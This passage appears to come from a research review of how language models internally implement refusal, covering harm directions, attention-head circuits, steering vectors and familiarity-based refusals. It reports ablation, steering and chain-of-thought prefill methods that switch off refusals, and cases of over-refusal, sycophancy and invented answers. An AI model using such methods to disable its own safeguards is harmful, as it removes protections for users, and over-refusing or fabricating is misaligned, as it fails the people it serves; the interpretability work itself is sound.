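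Individual prompts varied a lot around these averages. When the researchers classified each prompt by the sign of its harm score, 93.9% of the harmful prompts that Llama 2 had answered registered as harmful. The figure was 59.3% for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. So in the two newer models, over 40% of these prompts did not register as harmful on this measure, and the models may have answered them because they failed to recognise the harm.

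Zhao and colleagues call the score the model's belief about harm, but it measures only how close a request is to an average of about a hundred prompts. On a separate collection of user content, the version built from Qwen2 identified only 21.5% of the sexual material. Adding a few such examples to the average raised this to 94.1%. A low score can therefore mean that the request differs from the prompts used in the average, rather than that the model has failed to detect harm. The researchers describe their result as an existence proof and note that they tested only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

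A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request must still produce the harmful text. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified parameters that contributed to harmful replies but were relatively unimportant for ordinary tasks. After they removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters, the models wrote far less harmful text, even when kept from refusing, but could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks. The models also refused too much, which suggests that some of the removed parameters normally suppress refusal. Orgad and colleagues claim only that the parameters are necessary for harmful replies, since the rest of the model still does most of the writing.

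A learned step, which *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) calls routing, connects a recognised harm to a particular response. The companion paper *How Alignment Routes* (2026) gives an example from outside ordinary safety training. Researchers could tell from the middle layers of four models whether a prompt was politically sensitive. Although the models detected much the same thing, their replies in Chinese varied between propaganda, evasion, accurate answers and refusals.

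### Which information refusal draws on

Reblitz-Richardson investigated whether OLMo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-OSS-20B refuse requests using everything they represent about right and wrong, or only a narrower signal of harm. The study first measured each model's moral information with short stories about actions, fables, and everyday moral judgements. For each of these three sources, the difference between the model's mean activations on moral and neutral texts gave one direction. The study calls the set of all combinations of these three directions the moral subspace.

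OLMo's developers release versions of the model from different points in training, so researchers can see when these representations form. The moral directions had settled by the end of pretraining, and post-training rotated them by about 40 degrees without rebuilding them. For refusal, pretraining supplies at most a weak precursor. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests in the base model had a cosine of only 0.155 with the refusal direction in the finished assistant, about twice what comparable random directions reach.

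The main causal test used pairs of closely matched requests, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help handling the employer's money honestly. Reblitz-Richardson patched activations from one request of a pair into the other and measured how far this moved the coordinate along the refusal direction. The next step was to patch only the part of the activation that lies along the k directions on which moral and neutral texts differ most:

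R(k) = change from the restricted patch / change from the full patch

If R(3) is 0.27, three moral directions account for 27% of the effect. The study also calculated this ratio for a direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgements.

| Moral directions patched | Share of the effect on refusal | Share of the effect on moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
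| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

In OLMo, patching along more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. For refusal, patching along a single harm direction had a share of 0.33, at least as large as the share for all sixteen moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model depends on information about harm and not on most of the moral information used in judgement.

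The first half of that conclusion is too strong. If the harm direction carries a third of the effect, about two thirds comes from content that the study does not identify. The contrast with judgement is also uncertain. The only interval reported for the difference between the two shares, from 42 pairs, runs from −0.07 to 0.39, and the study estimates that settling the matter would take about 140 pairs. The contrast also depends on depth. The table comes from layer 16, but at layer 12 the shares were close, at 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgement. In one test, OLMo refused only about 17% of the requests with the most harmful intent, so the patches mostly show movement in an internal signal and are weak evidence about actual refusals.

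Llama is the clearest exception. At layer 12, the moral directions carried 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, while the harm direction alone carried 0.59. Refusal in Llama therefore seems to use broad moral information. Consistent with this, removing Llama's refusal direction lowered its accuracy on moral questions from 75% to 60.4%, and nothing comparable happened in OLMo or Qwen. Refusal in Qwen used more than the single harm signal, but the study had too few pairs (19) to determine how much more.

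The evidence for GPT-OSS is only correlational. While the model was writing its chain of thought, its refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with other moral content. At the instruction token, the similarity with the harm direction was 0.977, but both directions come from overlapping prompts there, so a high value was almost guaranteed.

Ablating one direction failed on GPT-OSS. Ablating the direction from the end of the prompt reversed only 4% of refusals on held-out requests, and ablating one from the last token of the chain of thought reversed none. Ablating a third, averaged over the whole chain of thought, stopped 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. That result is not evidence about refusal in particular, because a model that cannot write coherent text cannot write a coherent refusal.

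The chain of thought may be the reason. When Reblitz-Richardson started the model's reasoning with an argument that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused all seven requests tested. Starting it with the opposite argument reversed six of ten refusals, and five of ten in a repeat. These samples are small, but they suggest that whether a reasoning model refuses can depend partly on the text it writes while reasoning, which a direction measured at one token could easily miss.

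### A search for the circuit in Gemma 2B

None of this identifies the components that carry information from the request to the refusal signal. In *Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT*, Tan looked for them in a small chat model with 18 layers. The study is an unreviewed work sample from an application to a research mentoring programme, but it examines the layers in more detail than most published studies.

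Tan used three pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a request for a manual on assembling a bomb and the same request about a table. The subject word comes two tokens before the end of the formatted prompt. Tan scored each run by subtracting the average logit of all other tokens from the logit of "I", which usually begins Gemma's refusals. The score was about 25 on the harmful prompts and 18 on the harmless ones.

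The coordinate along the refusal direction was the same for harmful and harmless prompts up to layer 3. The gap then grew until about layer 12 and changed little afterwards. To see where the difference came from, Tan copied activations from the harmful runs into the harmless ones. Before about layer 6, this raised the refusal score only when done at the subject word. Between there and layer 12, copying at either the subject word or the last token had some effect. After layer 12, only copying at the last token raised the score.

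Tan interprets this as three stages. Early layers add information about the subject word, middle layers move it to the last token and write the refusal signal, and late layers produce the words of the reply. Patching groups of components in the other direction, from harmless runs into harmful ones, showed the same pattern. The early MLPs mattered at the subject word, both attention and MLPs mattered in the middle layers at the last token, and after that only the MLPs mattered. The refusal direction barely overlaps with the direction for any output token, so components in the late layers have to convert it into words.

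The features that Khindkar and Povarova found in the larger Gemma-2-9B fit this order fairly well. At layer 9, the top features for harmful requests respond to step-by-step guides, do-it-yourself projects and chemical reactions. The apology and warning features come much later, at layer 31. The early features seem to reflect the kind of request more than its harm. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) describes a related division, in which attention detects harm and MLPs produce the refusal.

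Tan then picked out, from the 48 attention heads in the middle layers, eight that attend strongly from the last token to the subject word. Replacing their outputs on harmful prompts with those from harmless prompts produced 90% of the drop in the refusal score. On these prompts, the eight heads seem to carry most of the information the model needs in order to refuse.

The replies complicate this, because the heads had apparently carried over what the object was as well as whether it was harmful. After the swap, Gemma's answer about assembling a bomb listed pieces of wood, bolts, nuts and washers, which sound like parts for a table. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this problem with their Louvre and Colosseum prompts. It doesn't explain the whole effect, since the other two answers were still about gangs and drugs. The reverse swap restored 70% of the score, but Gemma refused only one of the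 three harmless requests, saying that assembling a table could be dangerous.

On a larger and more varied set of prompts, patching the eight heads still changed the score but did not lower the refusal rate. Tan suspects that the heads matter only when the subject comes at the end of the instruction, as it does in all three templates. Even on those templates, patching single attention or MLP blocks had little effect, partly because later components compensated (self-repair). Tan found no crisp circuit, doubts that one exists, and calls the work a largely negative result.

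This negative result shows how easily a small set of heads can be mistaken for a circuit, though three prompt pairs are too few to rule one out in general. The 90% figure is accurate for the prompts Tan used, and a researcher who ran no further tests could have reported that eight heads control refusal in Gemma.

### Whether refusal is localised

Other work in 2026 seems to locate refusal much more precisely. *How Alignment Routes*, from April, reports that an attention head in the middle layers acts as a gate between recognising content and refusing, and that later heads amplify its signal. In Qwen3-8B, the strongest trigger among the heads tested was in layer 17. Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B showed the same sequence at different places in the network. *Localizing Safety Alignment*, from August, comes closest to finding that refusal depends on a narrow band of layers. When weights were transplanted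 in two model families, refusal depended mostly on MLPs, and layers 8 to 11 repeatedly ranked highest.

These findings conflict less with Tan's than they appear to, because "localised" can refer to layers or to components, and a computation concentrated in a few layers can still involve dozens of components. Tan's middle stage covers a third of Gemma's layers, and that third contains 48 heads and six MLPs. Reblitz-Richardson found a similar pattern in OLMo. The ten heads that contributed most to the refusal signal are all in layers 11 to 16 of 32, but together they account for only 45% of the attention heads' contribution. It takes 67 heads to reach 80%, and MLPs supply 38% of the whole signal.

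A narrow band of layers can also be necessary for refusal without producing it alone. If layers 8 to 11 turn a harm signal into a refusal signal, disrupting them will stop refusals even though earlier layers detect the harm and later ones generate the apology. *Localizing Safety Alignment* claims to show only where a model stores refusal behaviour, not how the model computes it.

The 67 heads in OLMo do not rule out a gate. The ranking there depends on how much each head writes along the refusal direction, but *How Alignment Routes* reports that its gate contributes little to the final output and cannot produce a refusal without the later heads, so a gate like that could rank near the bottom. Tan's experience suggests that a head that starts refusals in one format may do nothing in another, which is a reason to test any proposed gate on prompts with a different structure.

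Results also vary between models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) ranked attention heads by how closely their output aligns with a direction shared by knowledge-based and safety-based refusals. The top heads were in the last fifth of the network in its Llama and Qwen models, but spread from 12% to 60% of the way through in Gemma. The late heads could be amplifying a signal from earlier layers, which would fit the gate account. The paper does not claim to have found a complete circuit.

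How a model represents refusal also depends on the type of refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) found that one vector captures refusals of harmful requests across different tasks, but mistaken refusals of harmless requests vary with the task and take more dimensions to capture. Linear probes could already separate the two types in early layers. A search based on obviously harmful prompts is therefore likely to make refusal look more uniform than it is.

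The results on MLPs are harder to reconcile. *Localizing Safety Alignment* gives them the main role, but in OLMo and Llama they contribute only 38% and 30% of the refusal signal, and attention heads supply most of the rest. Both results could be right if post-training mainly changes MLP weights that produce the information those heads later carry. To check this, researchers would have to run both kinds of test on the same model with the same prompts.

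## Whether the model itself uses the component that steering acts on

Changing a component can make a model refuse even if the model can also refuse without that component. In *Refusal mechanisms*, an early set of experiments on Llama 2 7B, patching a few attention heads was enough to make the model refuse harmless requests. But Arditi reports in a comment that the model still strongly refused a harmful request after the researchers ablated those heads or replaced their outputs with those from a harmless request. The model must have other ways to refuse. It may still use these heads in ordinary refusals and have a backup for them, but experiments of this kind can't settle whether it does.

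Evidence that steering controls refusal doesn't show whether a steered model refuses through the steps it normally takes or produces the same words through different ones.

### The same answer by another route

Suppose a calculator has stored a running total of 5 and the next instruction is to add 2. If someone changes the stored total to 8, the calculator shows 10. With the same change, an instruction to double the total gives 16. Someone could also make the calculator show 10 by tampering with the display, but then it would show 10 whatever the instruction was.

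In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained language models to track the state of a small puzzle through a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed the model's internal representation of one written state without changing the text. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the changed state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% when they made the same kind of change in random directions. Changing the next move changed the result accordingly, so the model was computing from the edited value.

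Shih and colleagues used ordinary steering to make a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model translate English into Spanish. The vectors worked, but they were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the change that a correct prompt makes to the same activation. When the researchers shortened the vectors to the length of that change, the vectors had almost no effect. Copying in the activation from a correctly prompted run at that one layer also had almost no effect. The steering had therefore changed the answer without recreating the model's usual state at that layer.

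These tests covered one task and one layer per model, and only the last token of the prompt, so they could have missed a usual state that is spread over several tokens or layers. The numbers also may not apply to refusal, where the difference-of-means vector has a more natural length, though Arditi and colleagues added it at every token.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove more generally that, under assumptions they consider realistic, almost surely no prompt produces exactly the activations of a steered model. This bears on whether a user could reach the same state by typing, but it provides little evidence about which components are responsible for steering's effect, because there are only countably many prompts and a continuous range of activations. Even a shift too small to change a single word of the output would almost always miss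 every activation that a prompt can produce.

### Tracing steering through a whole reply

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, looked for the components that carry refusal steering in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They treated each model as a graph in which an edge carries the output of one component to the input of a later one. Llama has 124,441 edges from the steering layer onwards, too many to patch one by one across a data set. The researchers instead estimated the effect of each edge with a method from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. The method compares a clean run, which shows the effect of interest, with a corrupted run, which lacks it:

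score(u → v) = (u_clean − u_corrupt) · g_v

Here u is the earlier component's output, and g_v measures how strongly the behaviour responds to changes in the later component's input. It is a gradient averaged over several points between the two runs, because the gradient at a single point may be near zero even when a larger change would affect the behaviour. An edge scores highly if its activation differs between the runs and the behaviour is sensitive to that difference.

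Most earlier circuit studies scored only one output token. Cheng and colleagues extended the method to whole replies by giving the steered and unsteered models the same reply, token by token, and scoring the positions where their most likely next tokens differed. About 10% of the edges in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect on the logits. The remaining edges carried almost none of it.

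The researchers also trained two other kinds of refusal vector for Gemma and Llama. All three kinds pointed in rather different directions, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42, but a circuit found with one vector also carried the effect of the others. Random circuits of twice the size carried less than 10%. Every circuit in this comparison carries the difference between a steered run and an unsteered one, and none comes from comparing ordinary refusals with ordinary answers. The vectors may all feed into machinery the model already uses to refuse, but these results don't establish that.

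One of their results hints at a difference between steered and ordinary refusal. An attention head separately determines how much weight to give each earlier token and what information to copy from it. When Cheng and colleagues froze these attention weights at their unsteered values, steering lost only 8.83% of its effect on average, compared with 64% when they froze the copied information. Since steering adds the vector at every token, a head can pick it up from the tokens it already gives weight to. In an ordinary refusal, information about harm first has to move from the words of the request to the last token, as in Tan's patching experiments, and steering may bypass this step. Alternatively, the model may already have completed the step before the layer where the researchers steered.

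### A circuit on each side of the vector

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, ask whether steering acts through the computation that the unmodified model uses. They studied refusal and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For refusal, they took the difference of means at layer 15 and divided the network there.

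A reconstruction circuit is a set of edges before the chosen layer that restores the coordinate along the vector after a specified disruption. A transmission circuit is a set of edges from that layer onwards through which a change to the vector affects the words of the reply. The researchers find both with Hanna and colleagues' method and score each circuit C in two ways.

Faithfulness, F, is the share of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs that remains when only the circuit's edges have clean activations. Necessity, N, is the share that disappears when only the circuit's edges have corrupted ones:

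F(C) = [m(C only) − m(corrupt)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupt)]

N(C) = [m(clean) − m(C ablated)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupt)]

Here m is the quantity the experiment measures. Suppose m is 10 in the clean run and 2 in the corrupted run. If m is 9 when only the circuit is clean, F is 7/8, or 87.5%. If m is 4 when only the circuit is corrupted, N is 6/8, or 75%. The researchers follow Hanna and colleagues' convention of calling a circuit faithful if F is at least 85%. A circuit with a backup elsewhere in the model can have a high F and a low N, while an indispensable circuit that depends on many other parts can have a low F and a high N.

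### The refusal results

To find the reconstruction circuit, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used an ordinary run on a harmful prompt as the clean run. In the corrupted run, they removed the refusal direction at every layer. They measured the coordinate at layer 15, summed over all the prompt's tokens. A connected circuit of 699 edges, out of 260,956 candidates, had an F of 98.84% and an N of 93.90% on 64 new prompts. These percentages measure how much of the coordinate the circuit restores and do not directly measure refusals.

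They next used a different set of edges, the 3,000 with the highest scores, which need not form complete paths through the network. They ablated these edges and measured the log-odds that the reply would begin with a refusal. They then restored the layer 15 coordinate to its value in the ordinary run at every token of the prompt, leaving the rest of the activation as it was after the ablation.

| Condition | Mean refusal log-odds | Equivalent probability |
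|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 4.943 | 99.3% |
| 3,000 selected edges ablated | −9.734 | 0.006% |
| Same edges ablated, coordinate restored | 4.099 | 98.4% |
| Same edges ablated, whole layer-15 activation restored | 4.943 | 99.3% |
| Random sets of edges ablated (three sets) | 4.55 to 4.70 | about 99% |

The ablation lowered the log-odds from 4.943 to −9.734, a drop of 14.677. Restoring the coordinate raised them to 4.099, which recovered 13.833, or 94.2% of the drop (95% interval 90.7% to 97.6%). The random sets show that the drop does not come simply from disturbing a few thousand edges.

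The same 3,000 edges also affected written replies. The model refused 93.8% of the prompts normally and 6.3% after the researchers removed the direction. It refused 95.3% when only these edges had clean activations, and 20.3% when the researchers ablated them. However, the restoration test measured only the start of the reply.

For the transmission circuit, the researchers steered the model away from refusing at layer 15, throughout the prompt and the reply. They treated the steered run as clean and the unsteered run as corrupted. A circuit of 8,000 edges, 4.12% of the candidates, had an F of 87.05% and an N of 99.69%. Steering reduced refusals from 98.44% to 3.13%. Refusals fell to 9.38% when the steering effect could pass only through this circuit, but stayed at 98.44% when it could pass only through a random circuit of the same size. Ablating the circuit blocked the steering completely,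 whereas with the random one ablated, steering still cut refusals to 7.81%. These edges almost certainly carry the steering effect.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also tested whether splitting the network at the vector is a good way to describe refusal. They joined the 699 edges to a separate set of edges after layer 15 and compared the result with a circuit found directly between input and output. With 10,699 edges each, F was 85.61% for the joined circuits and 71.10% for the direct one. A connected direct circuit needed 21,605 edges to reach a similar score. The split therefore describes refusal with fewer edges, but the first half passed its entire layer-15 activation to the second, so the comparison does not show that all the relevant information passes through the refusal coordinate.

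### What a deletion can reveal

All the reconstruction results depend on a corrupted run in which the researchers deleted the refusal direction. They then asked which edges restore it, which is a different question from how a harmful request produces it.

The method can give a circuit an almost perfect score even when the circuit omits the component that recognised the harm. Suppose an early MLP detects that a request is about explosives and writes this along a direction perpendicular to the refusal direction. A later attention head reads that signal and writes along the refusal direction. Both are essential to an ordinary refusal. Deleting the refusal direction removes what the head wrote, but the MLP's output can be the same in the clean and corrupted runs. Then u_clean − u_corrupt is 0 for the edge from the MLP to the head, so the edge scores 0. Leaving this edge out of the circuit does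 not lower F either, because its "corrupted" activation still contains the information about explosives.

Deletion also removes the part of the coordinate that harmless prompts share, which was 2.2 out of 7.2 in the earlier worked example. A circuit that rebuilds the whole coordinate therefore also rebuilds this shared part. Its size in Qwen2.5 is unclear, but summing over every token of the prompt could make it considerable.

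*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It tests four models by removing the refusal direction from the outputs of individual attention and MLP blocks. Removing it from 28% to 48% of the blocks before the chosen layer had 88% to 101% of the effect of removing it from the residual stream at that layer. The paper concludes that an identifiable mechanism assembles the direction. But this method would never select a block that detects harm and writes the result along some other direction, because removing the refusal direction from that block's output changes nothing.

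Siu and colleagues found that 9 of the 11 selected blocks in Phi-4-mini are MLPs. But when they compared what blocks wrote on harmful and harmless prompts, attention supplied most of the signal that distinguished the two kinds of prompt. Some of the selected MLPs may therefore write along the refusal direction whatever the request is.

The restoration result also follows partly from the experiment's design. The ablated edges received activations from a run without the refusal direction, so it isn't surprising that restoring the coordinate along that direction repairs most of the damage. But restoring one coordinate could have achieved little if deleting the direction in early layers had disturbed many other signals by layer 15. The researchers also restored the value from the ordinary run without scaling it up, which is better evidence that the model uses the direction than adding a large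 vector would be.

The experiment is evidence that, after this deletion, later layers in Qwen2.5 need little more than the normal coordinate to begin a refusal again. It doesn't show that the coordinate would be enough without the other information about the request, most of which the deletion may have left in place. It also doesn't show that the 699 edges are how the model gets from a harmful request to the refusal signal.

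Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu say that the reconstruction experiment does not identify how the direction forms naturally from the input, and that they are not claiming from the restoration result that all natural refusal is one-dimensional. They do not present the transmission circuit as the only circuit for natural refusal. They also note that they studied one model, and that their method returns one high-scoring circuit when others may exist.

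### Sycophancy under a natural change

The sycophancy experiments include a test that the refusal experiments lack. The researchers gave the model the same questions with an instruction to be sycophantic and with an instruction not to be. They computed their main direction by averaging activations over the model's responses, a method developed in Anthropic's *Persona vectors*.

Steering along this direction at layer 20 worked about as cleanly as refusal steering. On a scale from 0 to 100, it lowered mean sycophancy from 80.2 to 38.7. When the effect could pass only through a circuit of 2,998 edges, mean sycophancy was 39.4, compared with 79.7 for a random circuit. These results alone don't establish that the direction and its circuit explain sycophancy in this model.

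But the researchers then replaced the coordinate in the sycophantic run with its value from the matched non-sycophantic run. They measured the effect by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to stored sycophantic and normal answers. Replacing the coordinate removed only 29.73% of the preference that the instruction had created, while replacing the rest of the activation removed 48.51% and replacing the whole activation removed 80.80%. These are separate interventions, so the percentages needn't add up. Most of the natural change evidently does not depend on this coordinate alone, even though steering along it has a strong effect.

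The circuits differed too. The researchers searched for a circuit that carries the natural difference between the two instructions. Ablating one with 9,776 edges removed the sycophancy (N = 101.1%), but keeping only that circuit did not preserve it (F = 16.9%). Even with 99,979 edges, F reached only 76.8%. The researchers warn against comparing edge counts directly when circuits span different parts of the network, but the difference from the 2,998 edges for steering is still large.

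The evidence does not yet show that refusal is simple and sycophancy is not. For refusal, the researchers deleted the direction, but they report no test in which they replaced the coordinate's value with the value from a matched harmless request. Such a test is harder to design for refusal because harmful and harmless requests ask for different things, whereas the sycophancy pairs contain the same question.

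*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which examines how models explain their own answers, uses two interventions that would also suit refusal. One sets the coordinate to 0, and the other sets it to its value in a matched run. Neither requires choosing a steering strength. Suppose the coordinate is 7 for a harmful request and 2 for its harmless counterpart. If the model stops refusing when the coordinate is set to 2, it relies on a difference that normally occurs between such requests. If it stops refusing only at 0, the intervention may have worked by pushing the activation outside its normal range.

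Other researchers have started from ordinary prompts. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* uses gradients to find which early features most influence the refusal direction on a given prompt. For a prompt about hugging, the most influential was a feature for sexual content, a cause that a deletion experiment could miss. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, patching early attention outputs changed the model's final refusal signal, and restoring later MLP outputs undid much more of this change than restoring later attention outputs did. This evidence for a path from attention to MLPs does not depend on first deleting the refusal direction.

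Reasoning models complicate this further, as GPT-OSS did earlier. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that a chain of thought disrupts simple steering of refusal. It separately tests steering with the original chain of thought, with one regenerated during steering, and with none. A circuit traced with the text held fixed will miss any effect steering has by changing the written reasoning.

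## Refusing by default when a name is not recognised

A chat model may also decline a question because it lacks the answer. If someone asks which sport an invented person plays, the model may reply that it has no record of anyone by that name, or it may make up a sport. Pretraining naturally leads models to make one up, because a sentence about which sport someone plays nearly always names one. An explanation of "I don't know" therefore has to cover both the refusals and the cases where a model should refuse but invents an answer.

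### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had Gemma 2 models complete sentences with facts about them, such as who directed a film. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

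They then applied sparse autoencoders to the residual stream at the last token of each name. To find features for unknown names, they gave each feature a separation score:

s = (share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active)

A feature that is active on 85% of unknown names and 5% of known ones scores 0.8, the difference between the two shares. The researchers chose the feature whose lowest score across the four categories was highest, which ruled out features that respond only to one category, such as obscure songs. They found a feature for known names by reversing the subtraction. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name feature is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", while the known-name feature is active on the real versions. The middle layers contained the features that best separated known from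 unknown names.

Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of the model with each feature on 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction raised refusals to almost 100% in every category. It also made the model decline to say where LeBron James was born. Adding the known-name direction lowered refusals only slightly, though in one case the model supplied a date of birth for an invented player.

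The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations they changed, so they may not cause refusals in the usual way, as Shih and colleagues found for other kinds of steering. The researchers also altered the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. This drop is better evidence that ordinary refusals depend on the direction. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

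The autoencoders had learned their features from the base model, before any training to refuse, yet the features control refusal in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that post-training repurposed an existing mechanism. In the base model, this mechanism seems to affect how facts are recalled. When a model recalls a fact, certain attention heads in later layers move it from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention even to known names, and adding the known-name direction increased it.

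An unfamiliar name could therefore lead to a refusal in two ways. Later components might respond directly to the unknown-name signal, or the signal might stop the heads from retrieving facts, so that the model refuses because it has no answer. The experiments don't distinguish between the two. Freezing the heads' attention weights during steering, as Cheng and colleagues did for refusals of harmful requests, would help show which matters more.

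### Building an attribution graph

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the same kind of refusal through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They used attribution graphs, which show how features active on one prompt contribute to each other and to the next token.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one. The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The version for Haiku has 30 million features. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model, an approximate copy that is easier to interpret. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, the best copy predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts.

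For the prompt under study, the researchers therefore add back whatever the copy gets wrong, as "error nodes" that have no interpretation. They also freeze the attention weights at the values they had in the original model. The copy now gives exactly the original output on that prompt, although it may still compute it differently. Freezing these parts also makes the contributions to a feature t additive:

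hₜ = Σₛ aₛ wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature, wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t, and their product is one edge of the graph. Feature t is active if hₜ exceeds a threshold.

For example, suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 2. It receives 5 from features that respond to the chat format and 3 from features for an unfamiliar name, so hₜ is 8 and the feature is active. If the name is famous, the unfamiliar-name features contribute 0 and features for a known answer contribute −6, so hₜ is −1 and the feature is inactive.

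A full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it to about a tenth of its nodes, which typically loses 20% of the behaviour the graph accounts for. They then group features with similar meanings by hand. The simplified graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and they test it by changing the same features in that model.

### A refusal that a familiar name switches off

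When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. Without the chat format, it completed a sentence about him with "Pickleball". The graph for the apology contains features that promote the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. Features that respond to the chat format activate this group directly, whatever the question is about. Features for unfamiliar names, which receive input from a general feature for first names, activate it further. So the "can't answer" features seem to be active by default for any question, and the unfamiliar-name features for any name, unless something inhibits them.

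For Michael Jordan, something does. Features specific to him activate a group of "known answer" features, and both inhibit the "can't answer" features, which leaves the model free to answer "Basketball". The researchers tested this account by strengthening or reversing each group of features in Haiku itself. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these probabilities for the first token of the reply:

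| Question about | Features changed | Strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | – | Start of a refusal 99.7% |
| Batkin | Known answer | +5× | Chess 51%, tennis 14%, start of a refusal 9% |
| Batkin | Can't answer | −10× | Chess 39%, tennis 11.5% |
| Batkin | Unknown name | −20× | Chess 88% |
| Jordan | None | – | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | Can't answer | +20× | Start of a refusal 54%, basketball 34% |
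| Jordan | Known answer | −20× | Start of a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" 91% |
| Jordan | Unknown name | +20× | Basketball 99% |

Most of these results fit the graph. For example, reversing the known-answer features for Jordan raised the can't-answer features to three times their reference level. The exception is the last row, where strengthening the unknown-name features left the can't-answer features at 8% of their reference level. If unknown-name features promote the can't-answer group, strengthening them should push Haiku towards refusing. Even stronger interventions broke the model before it refused.

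Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this result and add that most of the interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Attention may be one of the missing parts. Ferrando and colleagues observed a feature in Gemma acting by changing where a head attends, but Lindsey and colleagues' graphs can't show this effect because they take the attention weights as given.

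### When a familiar name leads to an invention

Haiku also made a mistake without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. For Josh Batson, one of the study's researchers, it answered that it could not confidently name a paper.

For Batson, the known-answer features were inactive. When Lindsey and colleagues activated them at 5 times the reference strength, Haiku described him as a researcher with several papers but still named none. At 15 times, it invented a work called "The Batson Principle". For Karpathy, several of these features were already active, though less than for Jordan, and they inhibited the can't-answer group. When the researchers suppressed the known-answer features strongly enough, Haiku refused. Haiku therefore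 seems to have invented its answer about Karpathy because features that normally accompany a known answer were active when it did not know the answer.

Besides describing a switch for refusal, this account explains what sets it. Haiku uses familiarity with a name as a stand-in for knowing the fact in question. That works for Jordan and Batkin, but it should fail when the name is familiar and the fact is not. If the account is right, most of Haiku's confident made-up answers will be to such questions, and it will mostly refuse when a name is completely unfamiliar.

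*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, attributes such misfires to names that the model recognises without having any other information about the person. Karpathy does not quite fit this description, because Haiku evidently had some information about his field, since its answer was a famous paper on deep learning. It lacked a reliable link between him and a particular paper. The prediction is therefore better stated in terms of the gap between how familiar a name is and whether the model has the fact in question, and that gap can be wide even for a celebrity.

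A model that relies on familiarity should also make the opposite error, sometimes declining a question about an obscure person even though it knows the answer. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that using familiarity to decide when to abstain makes models abstain more often on rarely mentioned people and things, which could leave them less well covered.

The evidence for the prediction is still thin. Lindsey and colleagues looked for the misfire after seeing the mistake, and they report no error rates across names of varying familiarity. They also say that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes. Ferrando and colleagues don't fill this gap, because they discarded names about which a model got exactly one fact right, likely including some of the most useful cases.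 A direct test would keep the question fixed and vary the names from invented to famous. If the account is right, made-up answers should be rare for invented and famous names and most common for names somewhere in between.

Familiarity is unlikely to be the only influence. In the chat version of the older Gemma 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that was more active before wrong answers than before correct ones. Used as a classifier, it scored 73.2, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The feature also responds to text about undisclosed or uncertain information, so the model may represent something about its chances of answering as well as about the name. The researchers did not test whether the feature affects the reply.

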